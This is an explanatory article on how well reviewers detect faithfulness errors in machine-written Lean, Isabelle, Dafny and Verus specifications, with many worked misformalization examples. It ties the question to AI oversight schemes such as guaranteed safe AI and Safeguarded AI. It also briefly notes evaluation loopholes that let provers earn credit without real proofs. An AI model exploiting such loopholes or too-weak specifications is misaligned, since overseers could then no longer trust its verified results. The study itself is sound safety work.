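# Do people catch errors in formal specifications written by language models?

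## What does a proof checker certify, and what must a person still check?

A formal specification, or formal statement, is a claim about a theorem, a program or a system, written in a language that a computer can check. Mathematicians use formal statements so that software can confirm a proof step by step. Engineers use them to prove that a program behaves correctly on every possible input, whereas testing tries only some inputs. Specialists used to write nearly all formal statements by hand, but language models now write many of them from textbook theorems or descriptions of what a program is for. Researchers call this translation autoformalization.

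Software can check whether a proof establishes a formal statement. It has no access to what the author of the original sentence meant, so a person usually has to read the statement and decide whether it matches that meaning.

### Statement, proof and checker

A statement can be true or false, and writing it down does not prove it. Leonardo de Moura, who created the proof system Lean, illustrates the difference between a statement and a proof with the number 3 in his slide deck *Lean*. A number n is odd if there is a natural number k with n = 2k + 1. "3 is odd" is a statement, and a proof of it supplies a suitable k, here k = 1, together with the arithmetic. If someone offers k = 2 instead, the checker rejects the proof because 2 · 2 + 1 is 5. "4 is odd" is also a statement. It compiles, which means only that the software accepts it as well formed, but the checker will never accept a proof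 of it because it is false.

Research on machine-written specifications often uses four systems, including Lean and Isabelle. Lean is both a proof assistant and a programming language. According to the Lean reference manual, a minimal kernel only checks finished proofs, so bugs in the automation that searches for proofs should not cause Lean to accept a false theorem. Human experts review Mathlib, Lean's large main library of mathematics. Isabelle, which began at Cambridge and the Technical University of Munich, is also a general proof assistant, with its own formal language and tools for proving formulas in it.

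Dafny and Verus check programs. Dafny is a programming language that lets programmers write specifications alongside their code, and its verifier checks the code against them. Verus does the same for Rust, an existing language for systems software, and covers all possible executions without adding run-time checks. In both, a specification has two main parts: a precondition, which the input must meet, and a postcondition, which the output must then meet. Dafny's website advertises "provably correct code (w.r.t. specifications)", which means that the code is proved only to meet its specification.

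### Where the guarantee stops

Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026), in *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, follow a mathematical problem through five stages. Someone poses it in ordinary language, someone or something translates it into Lean, a prover looks for a proof, the kernel checks that proof, and a person or script reports the result. Only the kernel's check provides mathematical certainty. The original problem may be ambiguous or wrong, the translation may drop a hypothesis or use the wrong kind of number, and the report may overstate what the theorem proves.

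Even the kernel stage can go wrong. Lean versions before 4.20.0 had a bug that let one proof-search command report success without an ordinary kernel check, and Ammanamanchi and colleagues found the failure in at least three proofs from the model DeepSeek-Prover-V2. Patches and stricter tools can deal with such faults, but they don't fix a mistranslated statement, because nothing in the software is broken.

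The guidelines in the Lean community's *Did you prove it?* divide the checking in the same way. Most of the checklist is mechanical. The code must sit in a proper project, the project must compile, the build must include the file with the main theorem, and the proof must use no axioms beyond Lean's three standard ones. The last item is whether the work proves what its author claims, which no command can check. Anyone can define a complicated formula and name it TheRiemannHypothesis. Someone could even override Lean's definition of the natural numbers and then prove something that only looks like a famous theorem, so a reviewer has to read the definitions a statement depends on as well as the statement itself. Mathlib's maintainers have checked its versions of several famous theorems and conjectures. For a claim that Mathlib does not state, the guidelines require confirmation from a Lean expert.

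Lean's strictest procedure also needs a person to make sure the theorem statement is correct. The Lean manual recommends this procedure for high-risk settings, including proof marketplaces and "unaligned AI". Someone writes the statement in a trusted file, and a tool named comparator rebuilds the submitted proof in a sandbox, rechecks it and confirms that it proves that statement. According to the manual, the check is meaningful if the statement in the file is correct.

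### Fermat's Last Theorem with zero allowed

Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, gives a compact example of what can go wrong in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on his blog. Fermat's Last Theorem is the claim that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. Buzzard's Lean version amounts to this:

for all a, b, c and n in ℕ, if n ≥ 3 then aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ.

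A Lean statement of Fermat's Last Theorem that lets a, b and c be any natural numbers compiles, but it is false. Many mathematicians start ℕ at 1, but a note in Lean's *Fermat's Last Theorem Blueprint* describes Lean's ℕ as "The natural numbers, starting at zero". The statement therefore fails for n = 3 when a = b = c = 0, since 0³ + 0³ = 0³, and also when a = 0 and b = c = 1. Mathlib's version for n = 3, in *First Reductions Of The Problem*, avoids this by requiring a, b and c all to be non-zero.

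Buzzard thinks any mathematician competent in Lean would catch this one on reading it. He says that comparing formal and informal statements is typically, but not always, easy for a human expert, and he puts it first among the questions to ask about any Lean project, ahead of whether the code compiles. The length of a proof doesn't indicate how hard that comparison will be. Anthropic's AI-written proof of Fermat's Last Theorem is 13 million lines of Lean, but its main claim fits on one line.

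His example is also a fairly benign error in one respect, because the statement is false and no proof of it will compile. Somebody who keeps failing to prove it may look at it again. When a statement is true but has the wrong meaning, there is no such warning. If a slip restricted n to multiples of 4, the result would follow from the case n = 4, which Fermat himself could prove, and Lean would accept a proof under the name FermatsLastTheorem. Or suppose the hypotheses required n ≥ 3 and, by another slip, n < 3. No number satisfies both, so any conclusion follows. Such a statement is vacuous, meaning that it is true only because its hypotheses can never hold together.

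### Faithful, too weak, too strong

A formal statement is faithful if it has the same meaning as its source. *MathAtlas* (2026), a benchmark for autoformalization, counts a translation as correct only if it compiles and is faithful, because a statement can compile and still mean something different from its source. Such a statement is called a misformalization, and the false version of Fermat's theorem is an example.

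It can be hard to judge whether a specification has the same meaning as its source, because the source may have more than one. Lahiri (2026), in *Intent Formalization*, gives the example of a request to remove duplicates from a list. Given 1, 2, 3, 2, 4, one reader will expect 1, 2, 3, 4 and another 1, 3, 4. Each reading has an exact formal version, and nothing in the request settles which is faithful. Lahiri concludes that the user is the only authority on whether a specification is correct. Feng, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Faithfulness for Theory-Scale Autoformalization*, judge each phrase of a statement under an interpretation that they write down beforehand. That makes the judgement more precise, but someone still has to choose the interpretation.

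*Verus-SpecGym* (Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues, 2026), an environment for testing models that write Verus specifications, gives a definition for programs that is easier to apply. A specification is faithful if it accepts exactly the behaviour that the informal problem allows. A specification that is too weak accepts wrong results, and one that is too strong rejects correct ones. In the paper's example, a program is given a sorted list and a target number, and must return the leftmost position of the target, counting from zero, or −1 if the target is absent. A postcondition that only requires the target to be at the returned position is too weak. On the list 10, 20, 20, 20, 30 with target 20, it accepts position 3, although the right answer is 1. A postcondition that does not allow −1 is too strong, because it rejects the correct answer whenever the target is absent.

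For software, a specification that is too weak is more dangerous than one that is too strong, because the verifier can certify a wrong program without alerting anyone. When a specification is too strong, a correct program fails verification, which wastes time but leads people back to the specification.

In *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages*, Dai, Liu and colleagues (2026) had the model Qwen3.6-Flash write a specification 30 times for a program that returns the largest position at which a list element is smaller than the one before it, or −1 if there is no such position. Five attempts were correct, and eight made the same mistake of accepting −1 for any list. Suppose a program scans the list backwards but stops one step early, so it never compares the first two elements. On 6, 0, 1, 2, 3 it returns −1, although the right answer is 1 because 0 is smaller than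 6. The correct specification exposes this bug, but the common wrong one accepts the program. It would also accept a program that always returned −1 without reading the list.

An overly strict precondition makes the specification as a whole too weak, which a reader can easily miss. In Agarwal and colleagues' search example, one flawed specification has a precondition that requires a strictly increasing list, though the task allows repeats. An ordinary binary search for 20 in the list 10, 20, 20, 20, 30 tries the middle element first and returns position 2, which is wrong. A verifier would still pass the program, because the specification doesn't cover lists with repeats. Dropping the requirement that the list be sorted would make the specification too strong, so a correct binary search would fail to verify because it depends on sorted input.

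Researchers use "sound" and "complete" in opposite senses when they describe specifications. Agarwal and colleagues, like Dai and colleagues, call a specification "sound" if it accepts nothing wrong and "complete" if it accepts everything right. *VeriContest* (Xie, Pawagi and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 1,006 programming problems with Verus specifications, reverses the terms. It calls a specification "sound" if every correct program satisfies it and "complete" if no incorrect program does. Lahiri uses the terms as VeriContest does. A specification that accepts incorrect programs is therefore "unsound" in Verus-SpecGym but "incomplete" in VeriContest, and anyone who compares their figures without noticing this will mistake the dangerous error for the harmless one. Calling such a specification "too weak", and one that rejects correct programs "too strong", avoids the confusion.

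### Why AI safety researchers depend on the answer

In 2024 David Dalrymple and co-authors proposed guaranteed safe AI, a family of approaches that aim to give AI systems quantitative safety guarantees. These approaches use three components. A world model gives a mathematical description of how the AI system affects the outside world, and a safety specification gives one of which effects are acceptable. A verifier then produces a proof certificate that the system satisfies the specification relative to the world model.

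The proposal calls for the certificate to be auditable. That helps verify the proof, which is the step machines already check best. The certificate shows that the AI system meets a formal safety specification under a formal world model, but not that the specification or the model is right. If the specification is too weak, a harmful system can satisfy it and the proof will still be valid. If the world model leaves out some way the system can act on the world, the guarantee does not cover those actions.

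Safeguarded AI, a programme Dalrymple started at ARIA, a British government research funder, is now working on a version of this plan. Nora Ammann, who now directs it, writes in the programme's revised thesis of May 2026, *Safeguarded AI*, that as verification scales up, "the trust base concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions", which people need to understand and audit with care. One strand of the programme pays for tools to help them do this, for instance by revealing edge cases and hidden assumptions. The hope is that a small human team can reliably audit the work of a much larger number of AI agents.

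The plan still relies on human audit, though other parts of it have changed. The original thesis aimed for a consensus that powerful AI should be deployed only through verifiable "gatekeeper" frameworks. Ammann now considers timely international agreement on this less likely, and the programme has turned towards verified software and infrastructure, with cybersecurity first. The reliance on human audit may well have grown, because the agents now produce much more. The specifications the programme has in view are also much harder to read than a line about whole numbers. One example in the thesis is an upper bound on the probability of a harmful outcome, relative to what would have happened if the system had done nothing. A reviewer has to judge what counts as harm in that formula and what "nothing" means.

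### How often reviewers catch errors, and whether AI authorship matters

Whether any of this works depends partly on the detection rate, the share of wrong statements that reviewers flag as wrong. Researchers also need to measure the false alarm rate, the share of faithful statements that reviewers flag as wrong, because a reviewer who rejected everything would have a perfect detection rate but be of no use. Both rates are separate from the rate at which models make mistakes. Suppose a model writes 1,000 statements, 200 of them wrong, and reviewers catch 80% of the errors with no false alarms. They approve 840 statements, and 40 of those, nearly 5%, are still wrong. Researchers can look for these remaining errors with a re-audit, a later check of statements that people had already approved or published.

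Whether reviewers do worse because an AI system wrote the statement is a separate question. Lahiri argues that AI-generated code looks right by construction, so its bugs are harder to spot than those in hand-written code, and that it arrives faster than people can review it. The same could easily hold for specifications, but Lahiri does not measure either effect on reviewers. Reviewers may also show what psychologists call automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output, or to overlook its errors, because a machine produced it.

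A low detection rate on machine-written statements is not evidence of automation bias, because the statements may be hard and the same reviewers might have missed the same errors in a colleague's work. To isolate the bias, an experimenter would have to show people identical wrong statements and vary only what they believe about the author. Comparing real machine-written and human-written statements answers the more practical question of whether AI authorship lowers detection overall, but it can't separate the effect of the reviewer's attitude from that of differences in the errors. Some developers try to compensate for human limits by asking a second language model whether a statement is faithful to its source. That model also has a detection rate and a false-alarm rate, and it may overlook the same kinds of errors as the model that wrote the statement.

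## What do wrong Lean and Isabelle statements look like when they seem right?

A wrong formalization can follow its source almost word for word. Ammanamanchi and colleagues group the faults they found in five collections of Lean problems by how they arise. Fidelity faults arise when a person or a model translates a problem into Lean. Evaluation loopholes let a prover earn credit without a real proof, for instance by citing an axiom that someone left in the problem file. Maintenance faults build up later, as Mathlib changes its definitions and people circulate different corrected copies of the same problems. A reviewer who compares a statement with its source is looking for fidelity faults, which the taxonomy splits into four kinds.

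| Kind of fidelity fault | What goes wrong |
|---|---|
| Specification | Conditions are missing, unnecessary or incorrect |
| Formalization | A premise or goal changes in translation, part of the problem disappears, or the hypotheses contradict each other |
| Domain and definition | The statement uses the wrong type of number or the wrong library concept |
| Lean encoding | An operation returns a default value where ordinary mathematics has a different one or none |

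The categories of error overlap. Ammanamanchi and colleagues list a dropped part of a problem as a formalization error in one place and as a specification error in another. They also describe specification errors as making a statement weaker than intended, and so easier to prove. This is true when part of the conclusion is missing. But a missing hypothesis makes the statement stronger, because the theorem then covers more cases, and it may be false in some of them.

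### Missing and extra hypotheses

Textbooks often put the extreme value theorem in one sentence: every continuous function on a compact set attains its maximum. On the real line, a compact set is one that is closed and bounded. Mohammad and Sheikh (2026), in *The Faithfulness Gap*, give a Lean version that follows the sentence closely:

```
theorem evt_B {K : Set ℝ} (hK : IsCompact K)
    {f : ℝ → ℝ} (hf : ContinuousOn f K) :
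    ∃ x ∈ K, ∀ y ∈ K, f y ≤ f x
```

A Lean statement of the extreme value theorem can be false even when it matches the textbook wording. One such statement says that if K is compact and f is continuous on K, then f takes its largest value at some x in K. The empty set is compact but contains no x, so the statement also needs the hypothesis `K.Nonempty`. A reviewer who compares the Lean with the English word by word won't notice anything missing, because the English leaves out the same condition.

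Phrases that count things cause similar trouble, since "997 points" ordinarily means 997 different points. In one problem from CombiBench, a set of 100 combinatorics problems, every two of 997 points are joined, each midpoint is coloured red, and the solver must show that there are at least 1,991 red points. An early Lean version introduced the points as `points : Fin 997 → ℝ × ℝ`. `Fin 997` is Lean's type with the elements 0 to 996, so this is a numbered list of 997 positions, which may all be the same. In that case there is only one red point. A later version requires the positions to be distinct.

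A missing hypothesis does not always make a statement false. Ammanamanchi and colleagues give the example of Exercise 3.8 from Axler's linear algebra textbook. The exercise concerns a linear map T from a finite-dimensional space V to a space W. The reader must find a subspace U of V that shares only the zero vector with the null space of T, and that T still maps onto its whole range. In current notation, the Lean version is roughly this:

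```
theorem exercise_3_8 (T : V →ₗ[F] W) :
    ∃ U : Submodule F V, U ⊓ ker T = ⊥ ∧
      range T = range (T.domRestrict U)
```

The Lean statement doesn't assume that V is finite-dimensional. The theorem holds in any dimension, although Ammanamanchi and colleagues call finite dimension essential. Every subspace of a vector space has a complement, so there is a subspace U that shares only zero with the null space of T and together with it spans V. Any vector v is then u + n, with u in U and T(n) = 0, so T(v) = T(u). In infinite dimensions this argument needs the axiom of choice, which Mathlib accepts. The Lean statement is therefore true, and it is more general than the textbook exercise, which follows from it. Some reviewers would call it unfaithful for that reason, and others would accept it. Noticing that a condition is missing is easier than working out what difference it makes, even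 for people auditing a benchmark.

Types can also add unintended hypotheses. *miniF2F-Lean Revisited* (Ospanov, Farnia and Yousefzadeh, 2025) corrected miniF2F, a collection of 488 competition problems. Some of the original Lean goals covered only non-negative real numbers when the problem was about all real numbers. Others used an equivalence where the problem had a function. The declarations differ by one symbol, `f : ℝ ≃ ℝ` instead of `f : ℝ → ℝ`, but `≃` adds the assumption that f is one-to-one and takes every real value. Readers tend to look for assumptions among the named hypotheses and skim the declarations.

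### Dropped parts and swapped quantifiers

In Problem 6 of the 1983 International Mathematical Olympiad, contestants must prove that a²b(a − b) + b²c(b − c) + c²a(c − a) ≥ 0 for a triangle with sides a, b and c, and determine when equality occurs. One miniF2F version includes only the inequality.

The inequality is correct, but the statement leaves out the question about equality. A reviewer who has just checked all those exponents may well stop without noticing the omission. A fuller version adds that the expression is 0 exactly when a = b and b = c.

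Some formal statements replace the original goal with an easier one. A 1981 Olympiad problem defines a function f by recursion, and the task is to find f(4, 1981). In the miniF2F statement, the goal is only to prove a rule for getting from f(4, y) to f(4, y + 1). Another problem defines an operation on a and b as aᵇ + bᵃ, and the task is to show that applying it to 2 and 6 gives 100. One formal version omits the operation and states only that 2⁶ + 6² = 100.

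A condition can also go missing from inside the conclusion. Ammanamanchi and colleagues quote an exercise about groups with 312 elements. The claim is that such a group has a normal Sylow p-subgroup for some prime p that divides 312. For a prime p, a Sylow p-subgroup is a largest possible subgroup whose size is a power of p. After declaring G as a finite group, the Lean version continues:

```
(hG : card G = 312) :
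    ∃ (p : ℕ) (P : Sylow p G), P.Normal
```

The statement doesn't require p to be prime, though the name Sylow suggests that it is. With p = 1, the subgroup that contains only the identity qualifies, and it is normal in every group, so the theorem is true and easy to prove without using the number 312.

Swapping two quantifiers can do as much damage. In Mohammad and Sheikh's third version of the extreme value theorem, K is non-empty, as it should be, but the conclusion is

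```
∀ y ∈ K, ∃ x ∈ K, f y ≤ f x
```

The correct conclusion requires one x that works for every y, but here each y can have its own x. Choosing x = y always works, so the statement is true of any function on any set. It still contains all the symbols of the correct theorem, which is probably why the change is hard to see.

### Subtraction, division and the value zero

Every function in Lean must return a value for every input of the right type. Mathematicians leave 2/0 undefined, but Lean sets it to 0. This lets people write fractions without first proving that each denominator is non-zero, and theorems about division include that condition where they need it. In the natural numbers, 2 − 3 = 0, because the natural numbers don't include −1. Lean also returns 0 for the real square root of −1 and for the inverse of a singular matrix (one with no ordinary inverse).

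These conventions are consistent, and a proof that respects them is valid. They cause errors because people read the formulas with school arithmetic in mind. Some default values are also nonzero. Mathlib defines the logarithm of a negative number as the logarithm of its absolute value, so log(−2) = log 2, although Ammanamanchi and colleagues list the logarithm of every negative number as 0.

One problem in FormalMath, a benchmark of 5,560 problems, compares two sets of numbers. M contains a² + 1 for every positive whole number a, and N contains b² − 4b + 5 for every positive whole number b. Since b² − 4b + 5 = (b − 2)² + 1, N is 1, 2, 5, 10 and so on, while M starts at 2. The correct answer is that M is a proper subset of N. The Lean statement is

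```
{x : ℕ | ∃ a : ℕ, 0 < a ∧ x = a^2 + 1} ⊂
{x : ℕ | ∃ b : ℕ, 0 < b ∧ x = b^2 - 4 * b + 5}
```

When b is 1, 2 or 3, b² is smaller than 4b, so Lean's natural-number subtraction gives 0 and the whole expression equals 5. The second set therefore no longer contains 1 or 2, and its smallest element is 5. It is now contained in the first set instead of containing it, so the Lean statement is false even though each formula is an exact copy of its source.

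Division of natural numbers has a similar problem, because Lean drops the remainder. The smallest whole number n with 1/2 < n/9 is 5. But in `IsLeast {n | 1/2 < n/9} 5`, Lean treats n as a natural number, so 1/2 is 0 and n/9 is 0 until n reaches 9. The smallest such n is therefore 9.

An exercise on sums combines division by zero with a difference in numbering. The textbook numbers its terms from 1 to n and uses weights j and 1/j:

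```
(∑ i, a i * b i)^2 ≤
  (∑ i : Fin n, i * a i^2) * (∑ i, b i^2 / i)
```

`Fin n` starts at 0. If n = 1 and both a and b take the value 1, the left side is 1. On the right, both sums are 0, one because it multiplies by 0 and the other because it divides by 0. The statement would then require 1 ≤ 0.

### Goldbach's conjecture with the pair (3, 3)

The errors so far in Lean's arithmetic make statements false, so nobody could prove them. Karazoupis (2026), in *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, deliberately constructed one that is true. Goldbach's conjecture is about writing even numbers as sums of two primes. For even numbers from 6 upwards, the version in the experiment requires two odd primes p and q with p + q = n. Karazoupis replaced the equation with a difference of zero. The statement amounts to this:

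```
theorem goldbach (n : ℕ) (h6 : 6 ≤ n) (hn : Even n) :
    ∃ p q : ℕ, p.Prime ∧ q.Prime ∧ p ≠ 2 ∧ q ≠ 2 ∧
      (p + q) - n = 0
```

The last line subtracts natural numbers, so the difference is 0 whenever p + q is at most n. Anyone who has done school algebra will read the line as p + q = n, which would be right for integers. With natural numbers, the pair (3, 3) satisfies the condition for every even number from 6 up. For n = 20, Lean calculates 6 − 20 = 0 and accepts the pair. Karazoupis tested (3, 3) on 999,998 even numbers, and it had the right sum only for 6.

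The proof uses ordinary primes, ordinary arithmetic and no extra axioms. It correctly passed all six kernel checks in the experiment, because the theorem is true as written. A person built this example to mislead, so it doesn't show how often models make the same mistake. It does show that a single minus sign can turn a famous conjecture into a trivial statement without causing any of these checks to fail.

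### A matrix group that contains only zero

Default values need not involve visible numbers. Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Compilation*, had a GPT-5.2 agent translate statements from university textbooks. One of them concerns a matrix group, which the source describes as a non-empty set G of n × n real matrices that is closed under products and inverses. The reader must prove that G contains the identity matrix. Apart from the declarations, the Lean version has this content:

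```
(hne : G.Nonempty)
(hmul : ∀ A B, A ∈ G → B ∈ G → A * B ∈ G)
(hinv : ∀ A, A ∈ G → A⁻¹ ∈ G) :
1 ∈ G
```

The ordinary proof is that for any A in G, the inverse of A is also in G, so their product, the identity, is in G too.

Let G contain only the zero matrix. G is non-empty, and 0 · 0 = 0, so G is closed under products. The zero matrix has no inverse, but Mathlib assigns it the inverse 0, so G also meets the last hypothesis. G does not contain the identity unless n = 0, so the statement is false. On paper, "closed under inverses" implies that every matrix in G has an inverse, but in Lean it does not. The three human reviewers gave this translation 10, 5 and 2 out of 10.

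### Hypotheses that contradict each other

CombiBench once contained a vacuous statement about an infinite word of a's and b's that repeats itself. The problem specifies that N is the word's smallest period, and the Lean version put this into two hypotheses:

```
(hW : Function.Periodic W N)
(hW' : ∀ N' < N, ¬ Function.Periodic W N')
```

The intended meaning is that the word repeats after N letters and after no smaller number. But N′ is a natural number, so it can be 0. Shifting a word by 0 letters leaves it unchanged, so 0 counts as a period of every word. The second hypothesis rules this out, since N is greater than 0. A prover can therefore derive a contradiction from the two hypotheses and finish the proof without using the rest of the problem. Requiring 0 < N′ fixes the statement. The original looks right because few people would think of 0 as a period.

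Zero does the same damage in a FormalMath problem about a sequence a₁, a₂, a₃ and so on. For every positive n, the sum of a_d over all divisors d of n equals 2ⁿ, and the task is to prove that n divides aₙ. The Lean hypothesis is

```
∀ n, ∑ d in n.divisors, a d = 2 ^ n
```

Ammanamanchi and colleagues point out that this includes n = 0. Mathlib gives 0 an empty set of divisors, so the sum is 0, while 2⁰ is 1. Therefore no sequence can satisfy the hypothesis, and the whole theorem is vacuous.

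The source's notation can also lead to contradictions. One inequality about numbers a₁ < a₂ < … < aₙ sets aₙ₊₁ = a₁ so that a formula can wrap around from the end of the list to the start. The Lean version stores all n + 1 terms in one list and requires the whole list to increase, but also requires the last term to equal the first. Both conditions appear in the source, but there only the terms up to aₙ must increase.

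### Library definitions that differ from the textbook's

The name of a library definition can mislead a reader who knows the textbook meaning. Mathlib's `HasSum b t` looks like the statement that the partial sums of the series b approach t, but it requires the sum to be t in every order of the terms. For real numbers, this means the series must converge absolutely, that is, still converge when every term is replaced by its absolute value. The series 1 − 1/2 + 1/3 − 1/4 + … converges in the usual sense but not absolutely, so `HasSum` is false for it whatever the value of t.

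Zhang and colleagues found a Lean translation of a textbook theorem that used `HasSum` as a hypothesis. `HasSum` requires absolute convergence, which the textbook theorem did not assume, so the Lean theorem was weaker than its source. Two of three human reviewers accepted it. Reading the line more slowly wouldn't have helped them, because the requirement comes from the definition of `HasSum`, which is in another file.

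In another output, the agent used Lebesgue integrability where the source was about Riemann integrability. The function that is 1 at rational numbers and 0 elsewhere is Lebesgue integrable on an interval but not Riemann integrable. Ammanamanchi and colleagues also describe a problem that asks for an antiderivative, with the usual "+ C" at the end. The Lean translation begins with `∫ x`, which looks like the textbook's symbol but means a definite integral, so the expression is a single number rather than a family of functions.

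A formal statement can also use the wrong operation. When mathematicians describe a cyclic group of order 2p as the integers modulo 2p, they mean the integers under addition. One Lean output instead matched a group's multiplication with multiplication in `ZMod (2 * p)`, Lean's name for the integers modulo 2p. No group can match it, because 0 has no inverse under multiplication and so the integers modulo 2p are not a group under that operation. Most of the human reviewers accepted this statement too.

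### Variables that do nothing and symbols that Lean fills in

Some errors involve a variable that the statement introduces and then ignores. Zhang and colleagues' agent produced an elaborate example from complex analysis. Let g be an analytic function on a connected open region Z of the complex plane. The source theorem gives two conditions that together are equivalent to g having a logarithm, which is an analytic function G with g = e^G. First, g is never 0 on Z. Second, g takes every loop in Z to a loop that can shrink to a point without crossing 0. The Lean version of the second condition is

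```
∀ x : ↑Z, ∀ γ : Path x x,
  ∃ γ₀ : Path (g x) (g x), Path.Homotopic γ₀ (Path.refl _)
```

The formal statement introduces a loop γ in Z, seemingly to describe what g does to it, but never uses γ again. The condition requires only that some loop γ₀ at the point g(x) can shrink to a point. A constant loop always can, so the condition is always true. The statement also wrongly lets loops shrink anywhere in the complex plane, including across 0, so every loop would satisfy the condition even if the statement had used γ correctly.

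The remaining claim, that g has a logarithm whenever it is never 0, is false. If Z is the plane without 0 and g(z) = z, then g is never 0, but it takes a circle around 0 to itself, so it has no analytic logarithm on the whole region. All three human reviewers rejected the translation. Software can find unused variables like γ, and Ammanamanchi and colleagues built a checker that looks for them.

A variable can also appear in the conclusion without its definition. A problem in ProverBench, a set of 325 Lean problems, solves x² + y² − 1 = 4xy with the help of u, which stands for y − 2x. Its Lean version declares u as an integer and never connects it to x and y:

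```
x^2 + y^2 - 1 = 4 * x * y →
  x + u * Real.sqrt 3 = (2 + Real.sqrt 3)^n
```

The equation on the first line holds when x = 0 and y = 1, so the second line would then have to be true for every u and every n. Adding the definition of u would not repair the statement, because the source also has a mistake. The correct formula has u + x√3 on the left.

The hardest errors to see don't appear on the page. Zhang and colleagues describe an output by Claude Opus 5.5 that counts groups of order n, but the source theorem concerns only abelian groups, in which the order of multiplication doesn't matter. To count abelian groups of order n, one writes n as a product of prime powers, counts the ways to write each exponent as a sum of positive whole numbers, and multiplies those counts. For example, 4 = 2², and the exponent 2 can be written as 2 or 1 + 1, so there are two abelian groups of order 4.

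The Lean statement counts the group structures on `Fin n`, treating isomorphic ones as the same. An isomorphism φ must satisfy φ(x * y) = φ(x) * φ(y), where the `*` on the left belongs to one structure and the `*` on the right to the other. But `Fin n` already has a default multiplication, in which numbers wrap around at n, and Lean uses it on both sides. Every structure then matches every other, because the condition compares the default multiplication with itself. The count is therefore always 1, and for n = 4, where the correct count is 2, the statement amounts to 2 = 1. A reader sees the right formula and assumes it uses the right multiplication. To find the error, someone has to make Lean display details it normally hides.

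If a model mistypes a variable's name, Lean's auto-implicit feature may also declare the misspelled name as a new variable, and the file will compile. Ammanamanchi and colleagues recommend switching the feature off so that the typo produces an error message.

### Which patterns carry over to Isabelle?

Early work on autoformalization targeted Isabelle. In *Autoformalization with Large Language Models* (2022), Yuhuai Wu and colleagues had language models translate competition problems into Isabelle, and about a quarter of the translations were perfect. Recent studies of errors mostly concern Lean. Mohammad and Sheikh report only a preliminary result for Isabelle, where their method for detecting unfaithful statements had an F1 score of 0.88, compared with 0.91 in Lean. F1 combines how many errors a method catches with how many of its warnings are right, and its maximum is 1. The similar scores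 suggest that the errors are about equally detectable in both systems, but they don't show which errors occurred.

Missing hypotheses, dropped parts, swapped quantifiers and contradictory conditions can occur in any formal language, because they arise in translation. Misleading library names carry over too. Suppose a school exercise describes a linear function with f(1) = 5 and f(2) = 8, and asks for f(3). The function is 3x + 2 and the answer is 11. A natural Isabelle version is

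```
theorem
  fixes f :: "real ⇒ real"
  assumes "linear f" and "f 1 = 5" and "f 2 = 8"
  shows "f 3 = 11"
```

At school, a linear function is one whose graph is a straight line. In Isabelle, as in university algebra, `linear` also requires the line to pass through the origin. Under that definition, f(1) = 5 implies f(2) = 10, which contradicts the other hypothesis. The theorem is therefore vacuous, and Isabelle would accept a proof that f(3) is 11 or any other number.

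Ammanamanchi and colleagues expect their taxonomy to apply to other proof assistants, but not their arithmetic checks, since each system has its own default values. But in Isabelle, as in Lean, natural-number subtraction stops at 0 and dividing a real number by 0 gives 0, so the false Goldbach statement would have the same flaw there. Isabelle's analysis library leaves the inverse of a singular matrix unspecified, however, so the set containing only the zero matrix is not a definite counterexample there. The auto-implicit feature and the default multiplication on `Fin n` are specific to Lean.

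Isabelle also has established tools for finding false statements. Quickcheck tries random values, and Nitpick searches systematically for small counterexamples. Ammanamanchi and colleagues note that such tools are harder to build for Lean because its types are more complicated.

### What it takes to find each error

The taxonomy sorts errors by how they arise. For a reviewer, it is also useful to sort them by what exposes them.

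| What exposes the error | Examples |
|---|---|
| Reading the whole line | The missing equality case, the swapped quantifiers, the unused loop γ, the undefined u |
| Trying an extreme case | The empty set, 997 identical points, p = 1, a period of 0 |
| Knowing the library | The Goldbach subtraction, the inverse of the zero matrix, `HasSum`, the multiplication on `Fin n` |

Testing a case works only if the reviewer calculates as Lean does. A reviewer who tests the Goldbach statement by hand, with n = 20 and the pair (3, 3), will get 6 − 20 = −14, which isn't 0, so the statement seems to reject the pair, as it should. A reviewer who thinks of the zero matrix may likewise dismiss it because it has no inverse. Both tests give false reassurance unless the reviewer runs them in Lean or already knows the default value.

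Counterexamples also can't expose a statement that is true but has the wrong meaning, such as the extreme value theorem with swapped quantifiers. A better test for such statements is to remove a hypothesis that the real theorem needs and check whether the conclusion still holds. For example, f(x) = x has no maximum on the open interval (0, 1), so the real theorem fails without the hypothesis that the interval is closed. The conclusion with swapped quantifiers still holds, which is a strong sign that it isn't about maxima.

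No checklist of this kind could be complete. A faithful translation has to resolve the ambiguities in mathematical prose, and *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) argues that this is in general harder than the halting problem, which no algorithm can solve. The result is about mathematical text in general, and a particular one-line theorem may be easy to check. But several of the errors above began with an assumption the source left unstated, such as that a set is non-empty or that a period is positive, and a reviewer has to know the subject to notice that it is missing.

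## What do wrong Dafny and Verus specifications look like?

A program specification can be wrong in most of the ways a theorem statement can, but a reviewer who knows what the program should do in a few cases can also check the specification against them. This works because every input either satisfies the precondition or doesn't, and every pair of input and output either satisfies the postcondition or doesn't.

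### Four sets of examples

Agarwal and colleagues' benchmark has 581 problems from Codeforces, a programming contest website. For each problem, a language model writes a precondition and a postcondition in Verus, and an evaluator tests them on valid inputs, invalid inputs, correct outputs and wrong outputs. A faithful specification accepts all the valid inputs and correct outputs and rejects all the rest.

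The first section described four flawed specifications for finding the leftmost position of a target in a sorted list, or −1 if the target is absent. Each fails on one of the four sets.

| Set | Example | Flaw that the example exposes | Effect on the whole specification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid inputs | 10, 20, 20, 20, 30 with target 20 | The precondition requires a strictly increasing list, so it rejects repeats | Too weak: a proof does not cover lists with repeats |
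| Invalid inputs | 3, 2, 3 with target 2 | The precondition checks only the length of the list, so it accepts an unsorted one | Too strong: a correct binary search fails to verify |
| Correct outputs | 10, 20, 20, 20, 30 with target 24 and output −1 | The postcondition does not allow −1 | Too strong: a correct program fails to verify |
| Wrong outputs | 10, 20, 20, 20, 30 with target 20 and output 3 | The postcondition does not require the leftmost position | Too weak: a wrong program can verify |

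The last postcondition is the easiest to mistake for a correct one. With shorter names, it is roughly this:

```
if pos == -1 {
    forall |i| 0 <= i < n ==> arr[i] != k
} else {
    0 <= pos < n && arr[pos] == k
}
```

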